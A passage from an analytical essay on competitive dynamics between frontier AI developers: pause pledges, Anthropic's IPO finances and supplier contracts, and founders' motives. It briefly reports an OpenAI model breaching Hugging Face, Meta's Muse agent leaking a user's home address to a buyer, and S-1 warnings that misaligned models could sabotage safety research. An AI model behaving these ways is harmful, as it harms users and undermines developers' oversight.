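This is compatible with RAND's call for more openness, because the two models are about different kinds of information. Abraham and colleagues want rivals to know how careful each other is, while Armstrong and colleagues find that it can be dangerous for rivals to know how capable each other is. A company that publishes a benchmark score mostly reveals its capability, which is the information that can be dangerous to share.

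### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In 2023, Anthropic publicly pledged not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. It dropped this pledge in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February and attributes the change to "a collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful companies would no longer be able to study how to make AI safe.

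This reasoning is almost the same as in the payoff table. In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that have less to do with rivals: its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to implement some of the strongest safeguards. So the change is some evidence for race dynamics, but competition wasn't the only cause.

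Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, which is a large lead in Armstrong and colleagues' terms. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make a strong case that its own risks are contained. This is the careful equilibrium of a coordination game. Neither promise applies when Anthropic is level with a rival whose safety is unproven, which is when both game-theoretic models predict the most danger. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

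In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the old pledge was weaker than it looked. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), written in a personal capacity, that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments.

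Under Anthropic's old policy, as Williams and Freund explain, the company would begin with strong safeguards and weaken them if others didn't match them. Now it will begin with weaker safeguards and strengthen them if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. This change matters in a coordination game because, if two companies each wait for the other to strengthen its safeguards, neither may ever do so.

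Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the update fairly favourably. Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised regular reports on the risks of its models, including some it hasn't released. The old pledge had also given it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a costly pause. They doubted that Anthropic would have paused anyway. Their main worry about competitors was that other developers would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

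There is some precedent for competitors copying Anthropic. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund count eleven companies in all that have done so. This suggests that a careful step by one company can spread, although a company gives up much less by publishing a policy than by pausing.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI had already said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that this line drew criticism.

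OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets fairly strict conditions for this adjustment. The company must rigorously confirm that the rival has made such a release, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the rival, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". OpenAI's reason for the clause is that such a release would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, and so limit how much the company's safeguards could achieve.

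If two companies both followed this clause, they couldn't cause the gradual decline in safeguards that Armstrong and colleagues describe, because they can't both be more protective than the other. However, a single careless company that didn't follow it could bring all the others down to just above its own level of protection.

### Whether there has to be a race

Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, has argued that believing in a race helps create one, and that the payoffs may not favour racing.

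Her point about payoffs is stronger than it may appear. In RAND's model, one country that hurries causes the whole harm of a catastrophe, and a second country that hurries adds nothing to it, so the second always wants to join in. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption about harm among those that could be changed. Suppose instead that the harm is 3 if one company hurries and 6 if both do. With the other numbers as before, a company whose rival is hurrying gets 1 by being careful and 0 by hurrying. It should then be careful whatever its rival does, and the dilemma disappears.

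Much depends on how much danger the second company adds. If the worry is that criminals will misuse a capability, and a rival has already released a model that has it, a second such model may add little danger. OpenAI's clause describes this situation. But if the worry is that a company will lose control of its own AI, each hurried project adds another chance of disaster, so a developer can't assume that its own haste is harmless just because a rival is hurrying too.

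The usual reply to Grace is that believing rivals will hurry can make a developer hurry, whether or not the belief is true. In every game that Abraham and colleagues analyse, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will want to accelerate too. Anthropic's conduct fits this. It rewrote its policy to prepare for a situation that it says "has not yet arisen". Its rivals can now see that it no longer promises to pause, which gives them less reason to expect restraint.

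But accepting this reply means accepting much of what Grace says. If beliefs can start a race without any difference in what the companies want, companies bear some responsibility for the beliefs they spread. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about Anthropic. The company races towards superintelligence to set an example of responsible practice, and he argues that this induces others to race too. He adds that a company could set the same example from second place.

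The reply does establish that one company can't end a race just by realising that the race is based on a mistake. It also has to convince its rivals that it will hold back, and find out whether they will do the same.

### When companies slow down first

The prisoner's dilemma doesn't describe the industry exactly, because two companies slowed down in 2026 before their rivals agreed to. Both also called for a joint slowdown. In August, OpenAI said that it had paused two weeks of reinforcement-learning training, in which a model learns by trial and error, and was still holding back its largest planned run. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that this followed a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by an OpenAI model and concern about the hacking abilities of another. OpenAI also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI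 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the extra computing needed for the company's new monitoring at about 20%.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models and moved early training of the next one from November to January (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, he called the six-week training delay proactive rather than a response to a particular safety problem. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones.

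Amodei called the delays costly. Yet Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped on the news, less than two weeks after their stock-market debut added a new source of financial pressure. Caution may bring other rewards too. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz thinks the effects are usually good, but worries that candidates may praise a practice because they think it will get them hired.

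Share prices move for many reasons, and six weeks may be too short to change who is ahead. Both companies also acted after dangerous incidents, when the risks of hurrying were unusually easy to see. But this is what we would expect if the companies were in something closer to a coordination game than a prisoner's dilemma. In a coordination game, a short delay that rivals can observe also gives them a reason to think they wouldn't be holding back alone.

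## Money: investors, suppliers and the need for revenue

The shareholders who welcomed Anthropic's pause and the suppliers of its computing power have given the company the means to build larger models and strong reasons to keep building them. The best evidence of this is Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October 2026 and amended it twice in November.

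### From investors to new models

People who buy shares in an AI company are mostly paying for future growth. PitchBook (2026), a research firm that analyses private companies, estimated that Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion in May required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year at that rate. Its revenue would have to grow by roughly 50% to 60% a year to reach PitchBook's range in 2030.

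The share sale in November raised expectations further. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), Anthropic sold 956 million new shares at $83 each, above its target range of $70 to $78, and its founders sold another 23 million. Including a planned $26 billion private sale to business partners, the total was more than $107 billion. The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, more than 50% above its May valuation, and the shares rose 17% on their first day.

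Developers spend much of this money on computing power, often before they know how much they will need. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* describes a draft in which the company told investors that demand for advanced AI would probably exceed supply and be "limited principally by the availability of compute". If that is right, a developer that waits until it is sure of its customers may find that rivals have already reserved the chips.

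Press reports give very different totals for what Anthropic has promised to spend. The $518 billion figure comes from the confidential draft and covers six partners. Anthropic left the total blank in the October filing, so journalists added up the contracts and reached about $800 billion. The company's own total, from its amendment of 10 November, is $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of this is due in the year after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Anthropic may never spend some of this money. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that almost a quarter of the total in the previous version of the filing depended on termination rights or on conditions such as financing and regulatory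 approval.

Anthropic needs a lot of revenue to pay for all this. In the first half of 2026 it took in $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier, and reported a net loss of $80.7 billion. But IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains that $72.4 billion of the loss, about 90%, came from revaluing convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares, and similar instruments that Anthropic had used to raise money. These became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the business. Anthropic's operating loss, which excludes this effect, was $693 million.

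Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for the computing its customers used. The company's operating loss came mainly from research and development. Training, research and its own use of Claude took at least $5.9 billion of computing, compared with $2.4 billion for serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five biggest contracts with suppliers would cost an average of $103 billion a year once they deliver, more than twice its annual revenue at its second-quarter pace.

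Much of the new revenue will have to come from new models, because customers can move to a rival whose models are better. The evidence is suggestive. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and by 47% in the third. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) connects the slowdown with a period when users disliked several of Anthropic's models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. But Anthropic was also short of chips. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss in the third after buying extra capacity at short notice. Revenue may have grown more slowly because the models were less attractive, because Anthropic couldn't run them for everyone who wanted them, or both.

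### What a six-week delay costs

One contract shows why a delay looks so expensive. SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, rents Anthropic capacity on Nvidia chips. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes the price from the S-1: about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. Six weeks is about 1.38 months, so the committed spending over a six-week delay is

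$3.1 billion × 1.38 ≈ $4.3 billion.

The same sum for everything due in the year after September 2026 gives $70.7 billion × 6/52, or about $8.2 billion.

Anthropic would owe SpaceXAI the $4.3 billion even if it trained on schedule, so that sum isn't the true cost of postponing a model by six weeks, as Anthropic did with early training of its next one. The money would be wasted only if the chips stood idle. Anthropic runs its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and its customers want more than it can supply. During a delay, it can use chips meant for training to serve customers, and buy less of the expensive short-term capacity.

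A delay costs a company the revenue the new model would have brought in, minus the extra revenue from chips freed by the delay, plus whatever the company loses to rivals. Suppose a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 20%. At the third quarter's pace of about $1.3 billion a week, getting it six weeks late would lose $1.6 billion. If the freed chips earned $1 billion from customers Anthropic would otherwise have turned away, the net loss would be $0.6 billion, before any losses to rivals.

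If a competitor released a better model during those six weeks and took 5% of Anthropic's business for a year, the loss would grow by $3.4 billion. The percentages are invented, but they show that the cost of a short delay can depend much more on what rivals do than on the rent. A developer would lose much less from a delay if every other developer delayed too.

### What Anthropic told its investors about the danger

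In the same S-1, Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic acknowledges this concern exists even "within our organization". Anthropic also tells investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research". If the models are misaligned, they could undermine that research or introduce weaknesses into the training of later models. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic thinks such flaws could be hard to detect, and that new models might develop too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them.

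Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1 as making recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", the core of its business, and as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals without it. On his reading, Anthropic also won't slow down on its own beyond accepting outside evaluators, though a month later it did delay its next model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* accepts that full self-improvement might make people more likely to lose control of AI. The New Republic quotes the S-1 as admitting that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

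Companies about to sell shares list every risk they can think of, partly because investors may sue over one they left out, so it would be a mistake to treat these passages as a confession. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that sprawling lists are common. Anthropic also had a reason to make its research plan sound indispensable to people who might pay for it. But Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played the danger down.

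However, the passages are good evidence that Anthropic knew of the risk. Fear of losing customers to a rival would be a weak justification by itself for taking that risk. Anthropic would need to show that the world is safer with it at the front of AI development.

### Suppliers with their own motives

Chip manufacturers and cloud companies can make money from the race whoever wins it. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) quotes the investor Veni Dhir, who calls them "the biggest guaranteed winners". The table lists Anthropic's largest contracts with them, using S-1 figures reported by Tom's Hardware and Infobae.

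| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in rent on five-year leases | Only on default |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, to 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion, to 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
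| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, to 2033 | If Microsoft seriously breaches the contract, or for capacity it fails to deliver |

Nvidia isn't in the table because Anthropic mostly uses its chips through other companies, including Microsoft and SpaceXAI. Nvidia has helped to finance its customers. In November 2025 it promised to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft promised up to $5 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity*. Some of that computing runs on Nvidia systems, so part of such an investment can come back to the investor as sales. Nvidia has little reason to care which developer wins, as long as they all keep buying its chips.

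Broadcom's finances are tied more closely to Anthropic's. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* describes a $63 billion deal in which banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding debt, Broadcom has to pay the difference. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding, 72.5% of it would be $29 billion, so Broadcom would owe $14 billion if the equipment sold for $15 billion. The most Broadcom could owe is about $43 billion.

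Under another agreement, Anthropic can borrow up to $42 billion from Broadcom to cover its lease payments. The interest rate is 9%, but it rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount, the higher rate would add about $1.7 billion a year in interest. The agreement therefore gives Anthropic a financial reason to grow quickly, even without pressure from shareholders.

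Amazon, Google and Microsoft each invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, distribute its models and develop AI of their own. Anthropic warned investors that the three companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its interests. These relationships could improve or reduce safety. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of a race, teams take fewer risks when they mind less about a rival winning. Google owns part of Anthropic and earns money from its growth, so it should mind Anthropic winning less than it would otherwise. But without Google's investment and chips, Anthropic might not be a serious competitor, and adding teams usually makes the race in the model more dangerous.

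SpaceXAI has the oddest position, because it sells computing power to Anthropic, whose models compete with its own Grok models. At full capacity the rent would come to about $37 billion a year, which is a good reason to supply a rival if the chips would otherwise be underused. Anthropic may in turn depend on SpaceX for revenue. Two business customers bring in about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, and The New Republic says they are widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft. Either side can end the computing contract at short notice once the initial periods are over, so Musk could take the capacity back if he found a better use for it.

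Once all these suppliers have spent heavily on infrastructure, they have a further reason to encourage demand for larger models, whatever they thought of the technology beforehand. They have to buy chips and build data centres before most of the rent arrives, and they lose a lot of money if a data centre has no customers. Anthropic is only one of those customers. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX expect to share the costs of Stargate, a $500 billion plan for OpenAI's infrastructure, according to CNA.

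By late 2026 investors had become more cautious about this spending. Gavin Ezekowitz of BFA Global Investors told Moran (2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*) that markets might be moving on from an early period of investing in "compute at any cost". Brad Gerstner of Altimeter Capital said his firm had reduced its holdings in AI infrastructure. But he also asked for $5 billion of Anthropic's shares, his firm's largest such request ever, so his caution about data centres didn't extend to Anthropic, which had promised to use them.

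### Who owns the developers

OpenAI changed its legal structure twice as its need for money grew. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, but donations could not pay for the computing power it wanted. In 2019 it set up a "capped-profit" company whose first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, with any excess going to the nonprofit. In October 2025 it replaced this arrangement with a public benefit corporation, a business that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Investors now hold ordinary shares with no cap on their returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept a large stake and the power to appoint the company's directors.

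A cap on profits gives investors less reason to gamble on an enormous success, because an investor who has already reached the limit gains nothing more from it. Without a cap, even a small chance of an enormous profit is worth something to them. OpenAI had planned to sell shares to the public in 2026, but Altman postponed the sale after the Hugging Face incident.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), most of its directors can be chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The founders hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Outside shareholders therefore can't make Anthropic hurry by vote alone. But Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees, who do have a financial interest, can together overrule the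 Trust. The founders sold about $1.9 billion of shares in November.

Staff can make a lot of money too. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, reported to the regulator that on 27 November he used options to buy 830,000 shares at $1.299 each and sold them for about $90 to $92 each (Rao (2026), in *SEC Form 4*). He gained about $74 million before tax. He still had options on another 11.1 million shares, so each $10 change in the share price would change their value by about $111 million. One executive isn't typical of all staff, but anyone paid partly in shares has some reason to prefer decisions that raise the price.

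That preference needn't always favour speed. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its pause, and an employee who has already made millions may find it easier to accept a delay or resign in protest. Shares give staff the strongest reason to resist caution when they think it would let another company take the lead.

### When money favours caution

Businesses, rather than individual subscribers, seem to be Anthropic's largest source of revenue. A business that lets an AI agent handle its money has good reason to pay for one that follows instructions. The New Republic describes how Meta's Muse agent reportedly accepted a low offer for something a user was selling online, then gave the buyer the user's home address without telling the user. Mistakes like this can drive customers away. Anthropic also warns in the S-1 that it might have to withdraw or retrain a model "at significant expense"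 if it discovered dangerous capabilities after release.

But customers pay for reliability in the work they can see. A model could keep a company's accounts perfectly and still give useful advice to someone making a biological weapon. Customers also have little influence over models that a developer uses only for its own research, and Anthropic thinks flaws in those models might pass unnoticed into later ones.

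The law could make developers pay for harms that their customers don't notice. Several advocacy groups are suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. California sued OpenAI in November over the attack on Hugging Face. Large damages would give developers a financial reason to prevent accidents, and insurers may demand better safeguards before providing cover.

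This pressure is much too weak for the worst accidents. If one killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. Even if people survived, the owners couldn't lose more than the whole company. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion takes a 1% risk of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the owners' expected loss is only $15 billion, so they would have a financial reason to take the risk for any profit above that. Insurance might close some of the gap, but Anthropic tells investors that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident.

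Amodei argues that financial strength makes caution easier. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he said that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and that a stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing" (statement reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). His argument has some merit, since a company about to run out of money may have to release whatever it has. Anthropic, by contrast, had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and Mowshowitz calculates that more cash came in than went out during the first half of the year.

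Investors reacted less favorably to the prospect of legal limits than to Anthropic's pause. WGCU reports that technology shares fell after the midterm elections in November because investors expected the new Congress to crack down on the industry. Investors may tolerate a short, voluntary pause by one company but still dislike a law that slows every company they own. Some of the industry's investors also fund political campaigns against such laws. A developer might be more receptive to a law that also bound its rivals, since this would remove much of the disadvantage of waiting.

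Anthropic's money would also run out eventually. It had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including bank credit, and the November sales should have added about $105 billion. Together, these would cover little more than half of the $451.6 billion due before the end of 2030. Anthropic can easily afford to wait weeks or months, but it would struggle to pay for its contracts if its revenue stopped growing for several years.

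## Developers who build AI because they fear it

Before they had revenue to protect, some of the leading AI companies raised their first money from people who were afraid of AI. Several of the founders were afraid of it too, but they reasoned that somebody was going to build it and that the world would be safer if they built it themselves.

### Three companies and their founders

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI. Émile Torres describes its funding in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*. Hassabis and Legg both spoke that year at the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky had started with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Hassabis then asked Thiel for money, and Thiel gave him $1.85 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested the following year. Yudkowsky's blog posts had convinced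 Tallinn that AI might wipe out humanity, and he has since called it by far the biggest risk of the century. Legg wrote in 2011 that AGI was his "number 1 risk for this century".

After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, other people who feared AI began to worry about Google as a rival. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that if it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a collection of messages made public mostly through Musk's later lawsuit. In June Altman proposed that safety should be "a first-class requirement". By November he was planning bylaws requiring OpenAI's board to agree before anyone released a technology that might endanger humanity.

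Musk testified in court in 2026 that OpenAI exists because of an insult from Google's co-founder Larry Page. According to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Page supposedly answered that this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for caring more about people. We have mainly Musk's word for the conversation, but he does seem to have feared Google's laboratory, DeepMind. In February 2016 he wrote to his colleagues that it was causing him "extreme mental stress".

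Private emails are better evidence of motive than interviews, because the writers weren't trying to impress the public. The emails between OpenAI's founders show ambition as well as fear. When they discussed turning OpenAI into a company in 2017, Musk wanted initial control of it. His fellow founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman replied that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship" and that his plan would let him become the dictator. They also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it was connected with his political goals. One reader of the collection suspects that Musk would have found some other fault with his competitors if Page had never insulted him, because people like Musk want to do the most important thing in the world and believe they can do it best. Fear and ambition often lead to the same actions, so we can't tell from the emails which mattered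 more.

OpenAI began as a counterweight to Google, but within six years some of its own staff had left to compete with both. Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Tallinn led its first big investment round, which raised $124 million. Amodei had already told an interviewer that he could see no reason in principle why an AGI couldn't destroy humanity. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, signed an open letter in early 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. Four months later he announced another competitor, xAI.

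### How Musk v. OpenAI ended

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a promise to keep it a nonprofit that worked for humanity's benefit. Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reports OpenAI's reply that other donors gave more than $90 million, and that Musk had told the company it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

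The trial began in Oakland, California, in April 2026. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the lawyers not to get sidetracked by the dangers of AI. She also pointed out to Musk's side that "despite these risks" he was building a company in the same field, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026).

On 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The deadlines for his three claims had fallen between August 2021 and August 2022, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. Musk said he would appeal. The judge thought he would have difficulty because whether he had sued in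 time was a question of fact, and a lot of evidence supported the jury's finding.

### When joining the race lowers the risk

Altman's email to Musk gives the main argument for building a technology one fears, but it leaves out the cost. A new developer might build the first dangerous system in place of a less careful rival, which would be good. But it also hires researchers, publishes ideas and makes its rivals hurry, which brings the danger closer for everyone. If displacing the rival is the only benefit, entering the race lowers the total risk only if

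p × (R − r) > a

Here p is the chance that the entrant displaces the less careful rival, R is the chance of catastrophe if the rival builds the system, r is the chance if the entrant builds it, and a is the risk added by speeding everyone up.

Suppose R is 20%, r is 10%, and the entrant adds one percentage point of risk by speeding up the race. If p, the entrant's chance of displacing the rival, is 20%, it removes 0.2 × 10 = 2 points and adds 1, so the total risk falls from 20% to 19%. If p is only 5%, it removes half a point and adds 1, so the total rises to 20.5%. The founders could be equally careful and sincere in both cases, but they reduce the total risk only if p is above 10%.

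Some people involved in OpenAI's early years thought it had very little chance of displacing Google. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tesla, warned Musk that OpenAI couldn't raise enough money to compete seriously with Google. If it kept publishing its research anyway, he wrote, it might be "making things worse", because Google could copy every advance and apply it on a larger scale. That December Musk told OpenAI's leaders that without a dramatic change its chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." If he was right, OpenAI could not reduce the risk by displacing Google, and anything it did to speed up the field would only add to the risk.

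OpenAI responded by raising billions of dollars, which made it a serious competitor. But money that increases p usually also increases a. Suppose it raises the entrant's chance (p) from 5% to 20% and the added risk (a) from one point to three. Entry now removes 2 points of risk and adds 3, so the total risk is 21%, which is higher than when the entrant's chance was 5%.

OpenAI's effect on rivals began as soon as it launched. In December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to everyone on the new team, and he asked Musk whether he could raise their pay. The day after the launch, OpenAI gave each of the founding researchers another $100,000 a year. Two months later, Musk urged Brockman to offer still more, because otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind".

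The difference in care, R − r, is also easy to overestimate. Altman and Musk thought Google was dangerous, although one of DeepMind's founders had named AGI as his greatest fear. Sutskever and Brockman worried about Hassabis having too much power, then about Musk. People who are unusually confident in their own judgement are more likely to start a company like this, so we should expect founders' estimates of R − r to be too high on average. If the rival is the more careful developer, entry increases the risk even if it doesn't speed anyone up.

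A developer that enters the field also doesn't necessarily displace a careless rival. In October 2022, Altman told OpenAI's board in an email that he wanted to release a small model that people could run on their own computers, partly because this "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded" (the email came out in the lawsuit; Willison, 2026, reproduces it). This tactic would obstruct a careful newcomer as much as a reckless one.

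### Influence on rules and habits

Developers can also claim benefits that don't depend on winning, such as influence on the law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that Anthropic helped pass laws in California, New York and Illinois as part of its campaign to make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. This benefit belongs on the left side of the condition. In the example where entry raised the risk by half a point, a law that lowered it by a full point would more than offset the increase, provided the law would not have passed without the company.

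It is hard to know whether that is true of any of these laws. Amodei is describing his own company's achievements, and legislators might have passed similar laws without the company. He also says he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks, because he thought rules written so early might miss the real dangers. He may have been right, but a cautious developer with influence won't necessarily use it to support the strictest available rule.

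Anthropic's influence on other companies is similarly mixed. Many of them copied the idea of a written safety policy, but Anthropic has since dropped its own pledge to pause.

Amodei's more unusual argument about influence is that building a dangerous model can alert people to the risks. He thinks Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was very good at finding security flaws, did more than years of warnings to persuade policymakers that the risks were real. This could bring safeguards forward by months or years. But the model was also an example of the danger, and other developers now knew that one could be built. The demonstration makes the world safer only if it speeds up safeguards by more than it helps less careful developers reach the same capability sooner.

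### Safety research on powerful models

Developers who fear AI also say they need frontier models to study how to make them safe. Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021, expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers have systems close to being dangerous, because only those systems will deceive people or cheat on their tasks in the ways that matter.

Christiano had hoped that some safety methods, such as having AI systems debate each other or break hard questions into easier ones, would start to work on a small version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he says that the methods needed a model roughly a hundred times larger than he had estimated. This supports the claim that researchers need powerful models, but Christiano also draws the opposite lesson, that researchers could have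 worked on other methods and waited for somebody else to build the larger models.

If rivals are going to build frontier models anyway, a safety researcher needs access to one but doesn't need to found another company to get it. METR assessed Anthropic's research without training a frontier model of its own, although it needed Anthropic's permission. A researcher inside a company can usually see more and may have more power to act on what they find.

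### Unused computing power

An older argument for building early is that waiting would lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Suppose everyone stopped training larger models for ten years while chips kept getting cheaper and more plentiful. The first developer to start again could use ten years of improvements at once, and the world might go from weak AI to dangerous AI with hardly any time to adapt. People who make this argument call the unused computing capacity an "overhang". If developers built steadily instead, they would use the chips as they arrived and everyone would see the danger coming.

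Christiano made a version of this argument about spending. He would much rather the first AI able to transform the world cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because developers who start out spending little can increase their spending very quickly.

The recent growth in chip production has weakened this argument for hurrying, which assumes that chips accumulate whether or not anyone is training AI. That was more plausible when gamers and cryptocurrency miners bought many of the best chips. Now AI companies pay, through long contracts like Anthropic's, for factories and data centres that would not otherwise exist. A developer that builds early therefore uses spare capacity but also causes suppliers to add more. There isn't much spare capacity anyway, since customers already want more than Anthropic can supply.

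But the same growth makes the argument more important for anyone planning a long pause. If the world's computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, and developers stopped training for two years while the factories kept running, they would have about 2.5² = 6.25 times as much when they started again. After a six-week delay, they would have only about 11% more. Someone worried about a sudden jump should want to limit chip production as well as model training, rather than order more chips.

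### Training on human feedback

Safety research can make a product better, and a better product can attract more money to AI. The most disputed example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers people would rate highly. Christiano began working on this at OpenAI in 2017, when Amodei was his manager. He saw it as a first step towards supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to judge by themselves. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, whose success in late 2022 persuaded Google and Microsoft to compete much harder.

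In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended research on RLHF. He thought that researchers had to try the simple method to find out where it failed, and that others would have developed it fairly soon anyway. He made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models had put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He did not think a short delay in 2018 would have been worth much, because few people were working to reduce the risk then, and they would have achieved little with the extra time.

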